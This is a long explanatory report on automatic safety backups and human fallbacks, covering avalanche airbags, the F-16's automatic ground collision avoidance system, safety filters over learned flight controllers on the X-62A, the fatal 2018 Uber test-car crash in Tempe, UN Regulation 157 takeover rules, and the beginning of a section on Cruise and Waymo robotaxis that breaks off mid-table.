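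These calculations show how much extra risk would cancel the benefit, but not whether people take that risk. The accident data cannot show this either, because they include only people who were already caught. LITFL's *Does that avalanche airbag really help?*, a medical blog post, says in passing that this extra risk-taking has been shown not to occur, which is weak evidence. Outside magazine reports that some experts fear a false sense of security, and points out that the same argument applies to helmets and to the transceivers that help rescuers find buried skiers. Atkins, an expert the magazine cites, suggests switching off a transceiver at the top of a steep slope and noticing how much less risk feels acceptable. This exercise makes it plausible that people take more risk when they carry safety gear, but it does not show how much more, or justify leaving the airbag at home.

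Landing deaths in skydiving rose after 1993, following the arrival of the new activation devices. Sitter links the rise to faster parachutes. The timing could also suggest risk compensation, but an activation device does little for someone who misjudges a landing under a working parachute, so it gives jumpers little reason to feel safer when landing. It could still have made them bolder in general.

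### Why a plant is different

The counts support adding an automatic trigger to back up a manual one when the person has only seconds to act and a simple measurement identifies the emergency. For a skydiver, high speed near the ground nearly always means no parachute is open. Few industrial failures have such a clear sign, and the automatic systems at Macondo and Fukushima relied on much less direct signs.

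The 12% failure rate for airbag wearers also can't be used to estimate how often plant operators fail. An avalanche victim may be tumbling with an arm trapped, while a control-room crew may have half an hour but a much harder diagnosis to make. The rate is uncertain even for airbag wearers, because skiers whose bags worked well may be less likely to report the accident.

Jumpers' backup devices are also unusually easy to keep ready. Jumpers switch on their own devices, which test themselves at every start, and jump within hours. A blowout preventer may sit unused for months, and the people who maintain it may be far away when it has to work. Each jumper has a separate device, so no single explosion or flood can disable them all.

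## F-16 ground collision avoidance: automatic recovery at the last moment

The F-16 fighter has an automatic ground collision avoidance system, usually called Auto GCAS, that can take control to stop the aircraft from hitting the ground. Like a skydiver's activation device, it leaves the person in control for as long as possible. It keeps calculating whether the aircraft could still pull up in time, and takes over just before it is too late. Height and speed alone would not be enough to decide when to act, because fighter pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose.

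### Why warnings were not enough

The system is meant to prevent accidents in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, known as controlled flight into terrain. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) counts 34 such accidents among US Air Force F-16s between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014) estimates that these accidents account for 26% of F-16 losses and 75% of F-16 deaths. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, gives the same share of deaths but puts the share of losses at roughly half.

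Earlier systems warned the pilot, who then had to recover the aircraft. In 2011, Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues wrote in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* that most collision avoidance systems on fighters still worked this way. A warning is useless to an unconscious pilot, and a pilot concentrating on a target may not notice it. A disoriented pilot may respond by pulling back on the stick while upside down, which steers the aircraft towards the ground.

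On 5 May 2016, a student pilot turned at more than 8 g, eight times the normal force of gravity, which drained the blood from his brain until he lost consciousness. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes how his instructor, watching from another aircraft, called on him three times to recover. The instructor understood the emergency but could only warn him. At about the third call, Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

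Warnings also failed with alert pilots. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) wrote in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* that false warnings soon led pilots to ignore the warning systems or switch them off.

Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* says that the automatic system was fully functional in the early 1990s, but that a study of accident data halted the programme. In 2003, Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the study had not related the accidents to hours flown. After doing so himself, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots who reacted too slowly or could not react at all. The Air Force did not begin fitting the system to its F-16s until autumn 2014.

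### From position to pull-up

Skoog, who managed the project at NASA, describes how the system works in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*. NASA developed the system with AFRL and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin.

1. The navigation system measures the aircraft's position, speed and attitude, using GPS among other data.
2. The computer scans a stored terrain map around the aircraft's expected path. It keeps the highest point in each band of distance, which gives a simple side view of the ground ahead.
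3. It predicts the path of a recovery that starts now, including a short delay, the roll, the pull-up and the climb. The prediction takes account of the aircraft's weight, the equipment it is carrying and the available thrust.
4. It compares this path with the terrain, allowing for errors in both. If the path clears the ground by enough, the system does nothing and repeats the calculation.
5. When the margin is about to run out, an autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.
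6. Once the aircraft is on a safe path, the autopilot returns control to the pilot.

Keeping only the highest point in each band simplifies the calculation. It is also cautious, because a ridge off to one side counts as if it were straight ahead. In a narrow valley, depending on the shape of the scan, this could trigger a recovery the pilot does not need.

A single recovery manoeuvre is enough for a fighter because it can climb steeply. Transport and light aircraft climb less well, but they usually fly more slowly and can turn in less space. The open-source versions for other aircraft described in the FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* therefore have at least three manoeuvres: climbing straight ahead, to the left or to the right. The monitor must choose one as well as decide when to start it.

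### What waiting gains

A simplified example shows why the system waits. Suppose an aircraft is diving at 30 degrees towards flat ground at a constant speed V of 200 metres a second. In a pull-up at n times the force of gravity, about one g goes on holding the aircraft up and the rest bends its path upwards. The path is then roughly a circle of radius

V²/(g(n − 1)) = 200²/(9.81 × 4) ≈ 1,020 m.

The aircraft loses 1,020 × (1 − cos 30°), or about 137 metres, of height as it levels out from a 30-degree dive along this circle. It also descends 100 metres for every second before the pull-up begins. If the roll and the delay in the controls take a total of one second, the automatic system can wait until the aircraft is about 237 metres above the ground to start the recovery.

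A warning that gives the pilot three more seconds to notice it, understand it and react must come earlier than an automatic recovery, at about 537 metres. A pilot who dives at a practice target and plans to pull up at 350 metres would hear a false warning on every pass, but the automatic system would not activate.

A harder pull-up lets the recovery start lower. At 3 g, the recovery in this example would have to start at about 373 metres, so the system would interrupt more legitimate flying. At 8 g it could start at about 178 metres, but the system could wait only about 0.6 seconds longer than at 5 g, and such a hard pull could make the pilot lose consciousness. The tests also had to check that pilots could physically tolerate the recoveries.

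In a steeper and faster dive, the last moment to recover comes much higher. At 250 metres a second and 60 degrees, the same formula gives about 1,010 metres, or 3,300 feet. A trigger at that height would be far too early in a shallow dive, so the system predicts a path instead of using a fixed minimum height.

### Do no harm, do not impede, prevent collisions

Skoog's first design priority is to do no harm, which means manoeuvring only with reasonable certainty that the manoeuvre will not make the situation worse. The second is not to impede the pilot's mission, and the third is to prevent collisions.

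The first priority requires the system to check its own data. If it cannot verify the aircraft's attitude, for example, it stays inactive, because a pull-up in the wrong direction could cause the crash it is supposed to prevent. The condenser valves at Fukushima had the opposite default and closed when they lost their signal. Staying inactive makes sense on an F-16 because the pilot can usually fly the aircraft, so a short loss of the backup seldom matters. However, if the data were bad while the pilot was unconscious, nobody would be in control.

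The second priority can save lives, because pilots switch off a system that keeps interrupting them. As a hypothetical example, suppose one version would prevent 95% of ground collisions if it were always on, but pilots find it so annoying that they fly with it off a fifth of the time. It would then prevent only 76%. A version that triggers later and prevents 90% would be better if pilots always left it on.

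Engineers call an unnecessary or badly timed intervention a nuisance. According to *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025), researchers agree that a nuisance-free intervention is "timely and aggressive". The two go together because only an aggressive recovery can safely start late.

The flight tests measured margins in available reaction time, meaning how much later the recovery could have started and still avoided the ground. Skoog preferred time to distance because an aircraft loses a given height sooner in a fast, steep dive. A margin of 150 metres is 1.5 seconds in the first example but about 0.7 seconds in the steeper one. The plan for runs over smooth ground was to start with a margin of at least four seconds, then reduce it to 3, 2 and 1.5 seconds, stopping earlier if the crew became uncomfortable. Available reaction time also helps judge whether a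 recovery is a nuisance, because one that starts four seconds early may interrupt a pilot who was about to pull up.

The plan also included separate flights to check for nuisance activations, first in set manoeuvres and then in freer flying. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* (2010) describes the last flight in this phase, which passed low over the desert and through the canyons of the Sierra Nevada. An engineer on board saw the aircraft kicking up dirt from the desert floor, and there were no nuisance activations.

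One good flight doesn't show how rare nuisance activations are. The whole phase covered about 141 flight hours. Even if none had occurred in that time, testers could only have concluded with 95% confidence that they happened less than about once in 47 hours, using a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of hours). The evidence for collision avoidance was stronger, with more than 1,600 automatic recoveries over 103 flights and, according to Airman Magazine, no failures. Further tests from 2011 to 2014 used realistic missions to check that the system seldom interfered.

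*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* found that test pilots' trust depended on the system avoiding nuisance activations, on recoveries that resembled what they would have done themselves, and on training that demonstrated the system's reliability.

### The override and the recovery button

The pilot can override the system, according to Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology*. This protects against faults that the system's own checks miss, such as an error in the terrain map that puts a hill where there is none. But it also lets a disoriented pilot cancel a correct recovery. Designers can reduce this risk by requiring an action that an unconscious pilot slumped against the stick would not perform by accident. An override that ends after one recovery is also safer than a switch that turns the system off, because people can forget to turn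 the system back on, as they did after the bypasses in earlier accidents.

The F-16 also has a manual counterpart, the pilot-activated recovery system. A pilot who realises they are disoriented presses a button, and the autopilot returns the aircraft to a safe attitude. The pilot can do this high above the ground, long before the automatic system would trigger. Using the button also takes fewer steps than recovering by hand, because the pilot does not have to work out which way is up.

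The pilot still has to notice the problem before pressing the button. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* points out that pilots sometimes cannot tell that they are disoriented. The automatic system covers these cases. During the tests, the crew were also to press the button if the control room called off a run before the automatic recovery started, and then fly clear by hand.

### Saves and projections

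The table lists some incidents in which the Air Force credits the system with a save. The F-22, another fighter, uses a different version. Most of the F-16 details come from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* and Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year*, and the F-22 details come from EurAsian Times.

| Date | Aircraft | What happened | Height |
|---|---|---|---|
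| 5 May 2016 | F-16 | The student lost consciousness in a hard turn | Recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground |
| 6 December 2016 | F-22 | The pilot was disoriented over the Gulf of Mexico, heard a warning and recovered by hand | Warning at 1,540 feet |
| 23 January 2020 | F-16 | The pilot lost consciousness over Nevada | System took over at about 2,600 feet |
| June 2020 | F-22 | The pilot became disoriented in poor visibility over Alaska | About 2,600 feet at the end of the recovery |
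| 16 July 2020 | F-16 | The pilot lost consciousness over Nevada | System took over at about 4,000 feet |
| 2 March 2021 | F-22 | The pilot dived towards the Pacific while looking for another aircraft | System took over at 4,520 feet |

Both F-16 pilots in 2020 woke during the automatic pull-up and helped with the recovery, but the Air Force Safety Center said their own actions would have come too late. These cases are better evidence than most reported parachute saves, because investigators can calculate from the aircraft's recorded path what would have happened without the system.

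The 2021 incident also allows a rough check of the simplified formula. The F-22 was diving at 42 degrees and about 800 miles an hour, so by the formula it should have lost about 2,750 feet in a 5 g pull-up. It lost 2,790 feet before levelling out. The close match is partly luck, since the calculation ignores the roll and any change of speed, and the F-22's recovery may not use exactly 5 g.

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, which is undated, appears to give the Air Force's most recent total, crediting the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of its Israeli subsidiary gave the same figures as a minimum when announcing a sale to Israel, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. Pilots probably outnumber aircraft because one of the jets had two people on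 board. The counts also depend on what qualifies as a save. The Safety Center counts all three F-22 incidents, but Lockheed Martin counts only the one in June 2020.

The number of saves is plausible given the earlier accidents. The 34 ground collisions from 1992 to 2004 come to about 2.6 a year. By July 2020, less than six years after entering service, the system had saved ten F-16s, or about 1.7 a year, and only part of the fleet had it. The amount of flying had also changed, so the comparison only checks the order of magnitude.

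In 2014, Doby reported a prediction that the system would eliminate 90% of the F-16's ground collisions, while AFRL says it can prevent 98% of the fatal ones. Airman Magazine reported an Air Force estimate that it would save 10 lives over the F-16's remaining service life. The saves credited to the system already exceed that number. The F-35 programme office expects the system to prevent more than 26 ground collisions over that fleet's lifetime.

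### Crashes it did not prevent

On 4 April 2018, an F-16 pilot of the Thunderbirds display team died in a crash during practice. The U.S. Air Force investigation found that he had lost consciousness in a manoeuvre that took the aircraft from upside down into a dive. *Air Forces Releases Report on Fatal Crash of Thunderbird 4* (2018) reports that he was completely incapacitated for about five seconds and regained consciousness about one second before impact. The aircraft hit the ground 57 degrees nose down. At an assumed speed of 200 metres a second, it was about 170 metres up when he regained consciousness, and a 5 g pull-up would have needed about 460 metres of height even with the wings level.

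The FAA VAIL Project says that the F-16 has not had a ground collision of this type since the system was installed. The military definition includes crashes caused by loss of consciousness, so the claim can hold only if the aircraft in this crash did not have the system or was flying with it inactive. Display flying is a difficult case because its routines include steep dives close to the ground, which leave little room between a normal manoeuvre and an unrecoverable one.

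Some F-16s lacked the system because they were older. Popular Science reported that more than 300 F-16s with analogue flight controls would begin to receive it in early 2022, and EurAsian Times later reported that about two thirds of the Air Force's F-16s had it. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) says the Air Force is still expanding and upgrading the system.

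The system also does not prevent mid-air collisions, which AFRL says cause about 24% of F-16 losses, because its terrain map does not show other aircraft. AFRL has tested a combined system that avoids both the ground and other aircraft, but it needs a secure, fast data link between aircraft, and no suitable link was available when AFRL described the problem.

In other accidents, the pilot is conscious but the aircraft has a problem that an automatic pull-up cannot fix, such as a lost engine or too little runway. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on a crash of 24 April 2018 describes an F-16 that ran off the end of a runway during an emergency landing. KSL's *Military F-16 fighter jet crashes and bursts into flames in Michigan* reports that another F-16 crashed during a training exercise after a suspected bird strike and loss of engine power, although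 the cause was still unclear. Both pilots ejected.

### The X-62A and learned pilots

The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test new flight controls. Learned controllers have flown it, including in Air Combat Evolution, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a team that trained a neural network to fly it within six months. It is unclear whether automatic ground collision protection was active on these flights.

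The evidence is clearer for a related protection, filters that prevent collisions between aircraft. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analysed the hazards of a hypothetical test in which a neural network would fly an aircraft into formation with another. An automatic filter would prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside a permitted area, and a human safety pilot would be ready to take over at any time. The plan was to test the filter with a scripted controller as well as the network. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put a filter over a learned controller, but only in simulation, where the filter had to steer an X-62A away from another aircraft.

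A filter of this kind flew on the real X-62A in September 2024, but with a human pilot at the controls. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report 14 tests over five flights. Their system, Guardrails, also predicts what would happen if a backup manoeuvre started now, in this case a level 180-degree turn. But instead of switching suddenly to the backup, it mixes the two sets of commands:

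command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command.

The weight λ is e^(−βh), where h is the smallest safety margin along the predicted backup path and β is a setting the designers choose. At a margin of zero, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. If β makes λ one half at a margin of 500 feet, λ is one quarter at 1,000 feet and one sixteenth at 2,000. The pilot therefore feels a gradual change and usually keeps some control, but the intervention starts earlier than a last-moment switch would.

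In one test, the pilot tried to fly through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then a floor of 18,700 feet, and the system kept the aircraft between them. In another, he demanded far more than the 4 g limit, and the measured force exceeded the limit by only a fraction of a g. These tests show that the method can work on a full-size jet even when the pilot is trying to defeat it. They do not show that it can prevent a crash into real terrain, because the floor was a set altitude thousands of feet above the ground.

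The F-16's ground collision avoidance system works the same way whatever caused the dive, so it could in principle protect against a learned controller's mistake as well as a pilot's loss of consciousness. The Simplex architecture for learned controllers is also based on switching while a recovery is still possible. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that the F-16 system uses no machine learning, so it avoids the false alarms particular to learned monitors.

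Two design choices would need to be reconsidered for a learned controller, though. The F-16's system triggers late partly because pilots might switch it off if it annoyed them. A learned controller would not do that, so the backup could act earlier wherever the mission allowed it. The F-16's system also returns control after the recovery, which works because a pilot who fainted has usually woken up or soon will. A learned controller that has just flown at the ground may do so again in the same situation, so it would be safer to leave the backup in control until the safety pilot takes over.

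## Uber in Tempe: a human driver as the only fallback

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The woman in the driver's seat was the car's backup, the reverse of the F-16, where an automatic system takes over when the pilot fails. The car also had two ways of braking hard on its own, but Uber had switched one off and restricted the other.

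The main source is the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system. It was on its second lap of a fixed test route, travelling at about 45 mph in the right-hand lane of a dry, lit road. The pedestrian came from the left, at a place with no crosswalk.

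### The last six seconds

The table combines the car's data with video of the operator. Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Uber's system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; classified as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects an unknown object; predicted to stay still | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle; predicted to stay still | |
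| 3.9 | Vehicle; predicted to drive along the lane to the left | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates several times between vehicle and unknown object | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle; predicted to stay still | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle; predicted to ride along the lane to the left | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it | |
| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible, and a one-second pause begins | |
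| about 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | The pause ends; an alert sounds and the system plans a gentle slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer, which switches the system off |
| 0.7 after impact | | Brakes |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. It had slowed slightly, but only because its route turned right at the next junction.

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough, when the car was about 350 feet away, but the system failed to work out where she was going. It predicted an object's path from its type and earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever it changed the type, so an object newly classified as a bicycle had no recorded movement. The system assumed that an unknown object would stay where it was, and that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would usually follow the lane. Until the last second and a half, every prediction put her outside the car's path.

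Judging by the width of the road, she walked roughly 30 feet towards the car's lane in those 5.6 seconds. Her successive positions would have shown someone crossing at a steady pace, however the system classified her. Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because the software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only after tracking someone consistently as a pedestrian. Uber's operators, by contrast, trained with motorised dummies that stepped into the road, and they said they often met people crossing away from crosswalks.

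### Why the car did not brake hard

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document from the investigation, describes what the system did in an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required either of two things:

- braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), about 0.7 g;
- increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s² per second, a rate that engineers call jerk.

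The system first suppressed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the system did not alert her. If the danger remained, the system braked up to the two limits when that could prevent the collision. When it could not, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

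Uber introduced the pause because it worried about false alarms. A system still in development may detect hazards that do not exist, and a car that brakes violently for no reason can injure its occupants or cause the driver behind to hit it. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. Uber's concern was reasonable, though the investigators do not say whether needless braking caused any of these collisions.

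The NTSB accepted that a brief pause might make technical sense. The rule for unavoidable collisions is harder to defend, because it made the response weakest in the worst emergencies and applied after the system had already spent a second checking for a false alarm.

A rough calculation suggests that the jerk limit was as important as the pause. The car covered about 22 metres in its last 1.2 seconds. Removing the pause alone would have helped only a little, because the car would still have hit the pedestrian at about 32 to 35 mph. Under Uber's limits, braking built up at 5 m/s² per second and so took 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². With no pause and the limit of 20 m/s² per second that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 22 to 24 mph. These estimates ignore any delay in the brakes themselves.

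### Volvo's own braking system

The XC90 came from the factory with a system called City Safety, which warns the driver of a collision and then brakes automatically. It can detect pedestrians and cyclists. It worked when a person drove the car but switched off whenever Uber's system was driving.

Uber and Volvo gave two reasons. Their radars used the same frequencies, so each could have misread the other's signals. The brakes also had no rule for which command to follow if both systems issued one. These were real engineering problems, and a backup that interferes with the main system can make a car less safe. Uber and Volvo were able to solve them. When Uber returned to public roads nine months later, it had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system would have priority in which circumstances.

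Volvo simulated the crash with City Safety active and no response from the driver, varying the pedestrian's walking speed and angle over 20 runs. The car avoided her in 17 runs because braking gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. City Safety would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. Uber's system recognised the emergency only 0.2 seconds later, so hard braking at that point could still have made a large difference.

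The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. The car was also travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which City Safety could avoid a collision with a pedestrian or make it less severe. But Thatcham Research, an independent British vehicle safety organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. There is good evidence that City Safety would have reduced the harm, but 17 out of 20 is not a reliable estimate of how often it would prevent such a crash.

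### An operator nobody was watching

With City Safety off and hard braking restricted, the operator was the main protection against a sudden hazard. Her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. On the same stretch of road one lap earlier, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

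The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking in time to prevent the crash. This estimate is cautious, if anything, because two seconds before impact the car was still more than 100 feet away, and at full braking it could stop from 44 mph in about 70 feet.

Investigators named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. They also described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people check an automated system less carefully because it seldom fails. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. Bainbridge's argument about passive monitoring applies, but it does not fully explain why she was watching television against company rules. A more conscientious operator would probably have done better, at least for a while.

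Uber had made such behaviour easier to miss. Until autumn 2017, a second employee sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then had the driver record them on a simpler tablet, which let the company run more cars with the same staff. The second employee could also have spotted hazards, and would have discouraged the driver from watching television.

Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, usually only after someone reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others. The Tempe centre alone employed 254 operators, so occasional checks could easily have missed many more. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

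Uber's self-driving group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations was also responsible for safety, but had no experience in safety management. This helps explain how the company could remove several protections for separate, plausible reasons. It switched off City Safety to avoid interference, suppressed hard braking to avoid false alarms, and removed the second employee to save labour. Each decision made the remaining operator more important, and nobody had the job of considering the decisions together.

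The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators and its failure to guard against their complacency as contributing causes. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by methamphetamine.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed that December, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a maximum speed of 25 mph.

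| At the time of the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|
| City Safety off while Uber's system drove | City Safety's collision warning and automatic braking on |
| One-second pause before emergency braking | No pause |
| No hard braking merely to reduce an impact | Hard braking even if a collision is unavoidable |
| Earlier positions discarded when an object's type changed | Earlier positions kept |
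| One operator | Two, with the driver responsible only for watching and taking over |
| Occasional review of recordings | A camera that sounds a chime after several seconds of looking away and alerts a supervisor |
| Up to 10 hours of driving | Up to 4 hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after 2 |

Uber also created a separate safety department and hired experienced people to run it. It reran the crash in simulation with software from September 2018 and reported that the new version would have recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the engineers already knew which crash the software had to avoid.

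The company said that removing the pause had not led to more needless hard braking. That is encouraging, but the cars were driving slowly around a short loop. At 45 mph, the system would have to react to objects further away, where its sensor readings are less certain, so false alarms might well be more common.

### How long drivers take to regain control

Earlier on the same trip, Uber's system had alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later, so she could take over promptly when alerted. In the crash, the first alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

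Three seconds covers only a driver's first reaction. Understanding the surrounding traffic and steering steadily take longer. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues tested people in a driving simulator and found that they needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after the automation switched off.

Even how quickly drivers first react varies greatly. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and those reading a magazine were slower and more variable than those monitoring the car. As with control-room crews, an average would hide the slowest people, who are the most likely to crash.

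*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) compared 129 studies. Drivers reacted faster when the situation was urgent, when they were not holding a device or doing another visual task, and when they had practised a takeover earlier in the experiment. They also reacted faster to requests that used sound or vibration than to purely visual ones. But a driver who reacts quickly because a crash is imminent may still choose the wrong manoeuvre.

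### The transition demand in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane without continuous supervision. It allows these systems to operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing directions of traffic. The original version limited them to 60 km/h, and the current one allows up to 130 km/h.

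Such a car issues a transition demand when the driver has to take back control. The reason may be planned, such as a motorway exit, or unplanned, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings. Any built-in screen the driver is using for something else must switch off at that moment, which removes one of the distractions that slow a takeover.

The system keeps driving while it waits. If the driver does not respond, the system must perform a minimum risk manoeuvre, which normally brings the car to a controlled stop. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the demand before starting the manoeuvre, unless the car or the system has a severe failure. During the manoeuvre, it should brake at no more than about 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in 10 seconds and needs about another 160 metres to stop at that rate.

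Ten seconds is too short for the slowest drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment to take over, and far too short for steering to settle. But a late driver is much less dangerous here than in Tempe, because the car does not depend on the driver to avoid a crash. The remaining danger is that the car stops in fast traffic, so the current version also provides for systems that can change lanes during the manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder.

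The regulation treats sudden hazards differently. If avoiding a collision would take braking of at least 5 m/s², the system must itself perform an emergency manoeuvre to avoid the collision or make it less severe. Uber's design left these hardest cases to the operator. Assigning them to the system is better, because they give a person the least time to understand what is happening.

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted its first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Some automated cars will still need people to supervise them, and *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a response from the international motoring federation FIA, warns against underestimating the demands this places on users.

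### Warning, time, attention and practice

A warning is most useful when it does not depend on the system that has failed. Uber's alert came late because it relied on the same software that had wrongly predicted the pedestrian's path. Volvo's City Safety system had its own radar and camera, and would have warned the operator more than two seconds earlier. A separate warning system adds cost and false alarms, but it can catch errors that the main system fails to detect.

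Driving more slowly is the simplest way to give a driver more time. In simulation, Uber's revised software recognised the pedestrian at 88 metres, a distance the car would cover in about four and a half seconds at 44 mph and nearly eight at 25 mph. Slower testing provides less experience of ordinary traffic, so developers have to raise the speed eventually, but they should do so only once the automatic braking works well enough at the higher speed.

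A rule against phones did not keep the operator watching the road, so attention needs continuous checking. Her last look down began six seconds before impact. A chime after three seconds would have left her three seconds to react, which might just have been enough. Monitoring would probably have helped more earlier in the trip, since seven of her glances in the last three minutes lasted at least three seconds and a supervisor would have received several reports. Cameras reduce the problem but don't solve it, because they can measure where people look but not whether they are thinking about the road.

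Practice is the hardest of the four to provide outside a test programme. Uber could train its operators for three weeks and put them through staged emergencies. The owner of a private car may get no training at all, and will have fewer real takeovers to learn from as the car improves. A manufacturer therefore cannot count on an ordinary driver to respond skilfully, so the car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without that response, just as a driverless vehicle must.

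## Cruise and Waymo: automatic stopping and remote assistance

A driverless taxi has no driver to take over, so it must stop safely by itself when something goes wrong. It usually has a link to remote staff, who can look through its cameras and help when its software has low confidence in a decision. Both kinds of backup have failed in San Francisco. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath. In December 2025 a power failure left cars run by Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, waiting at dark traffic lights for remote staff who had more requests than they could answer.

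### The minimal risk condition

A minimal risk condition is the stopped or otherwise stable state that an automated vehicle seeks when it cannot continue its trip. The term comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE that defines the levels of driving automation. Despite the name, the risk does not have to be the lowest the car could achieve. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the standard asks only for a stable stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash.

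A car in trouble can drive on, pull over or stop in its lane. Driving on keeps the road clear but exposes people to the fault for the longest time. Pulling over gets the car out of traffic, but the car must first cross space that may contain a cyclist or a person on the ground. Stopping in the lane requires the least from a damaged car, but another driver may hit it, and it may block an ambulance.

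Cruise chose between these options according to how much driving ability the car had left. The table simplifies the scheme described in the investigation reports that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission.

| Degraded state | Condition of the car | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless fault | Keeps working until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and returns for repair |
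| 3 | Fault that puts its driving at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving functions | Slows gradually while steering away from places such as intersections |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving functions | Stops quickly in its lane |

The order makes sense because a car that can barely drive should not travel far, but it also means that the most badly damaged cars stop in the most awkward places.

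This scheme covers faults in the car. Cruise had separate rules for what to do after a collision, and they depended on how the software classified what the car had hit.

### Nine seconds on 5th Street

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Cruise car without passengers and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side when a traffic light turned green. A pedestrian was crossing the road on the far side of the intersection, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She had passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, with oncoming traffic ahead of her. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

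Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate the crash and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how the company had dealt with regulators. Parts of Exponent's report are blacked out, but the main timings are public.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph |
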